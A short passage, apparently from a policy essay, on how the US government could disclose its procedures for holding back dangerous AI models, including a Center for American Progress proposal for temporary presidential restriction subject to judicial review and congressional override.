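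The US government could also publish more about its own conduct without revealing its tests. For example, it could disclose who decides whether to hold back a model, how long they may take and how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Companies would then know what officials could demand, and a foreign government could read the law. That government would still have to judge whether a president would use the power against an American company if only China had complained.
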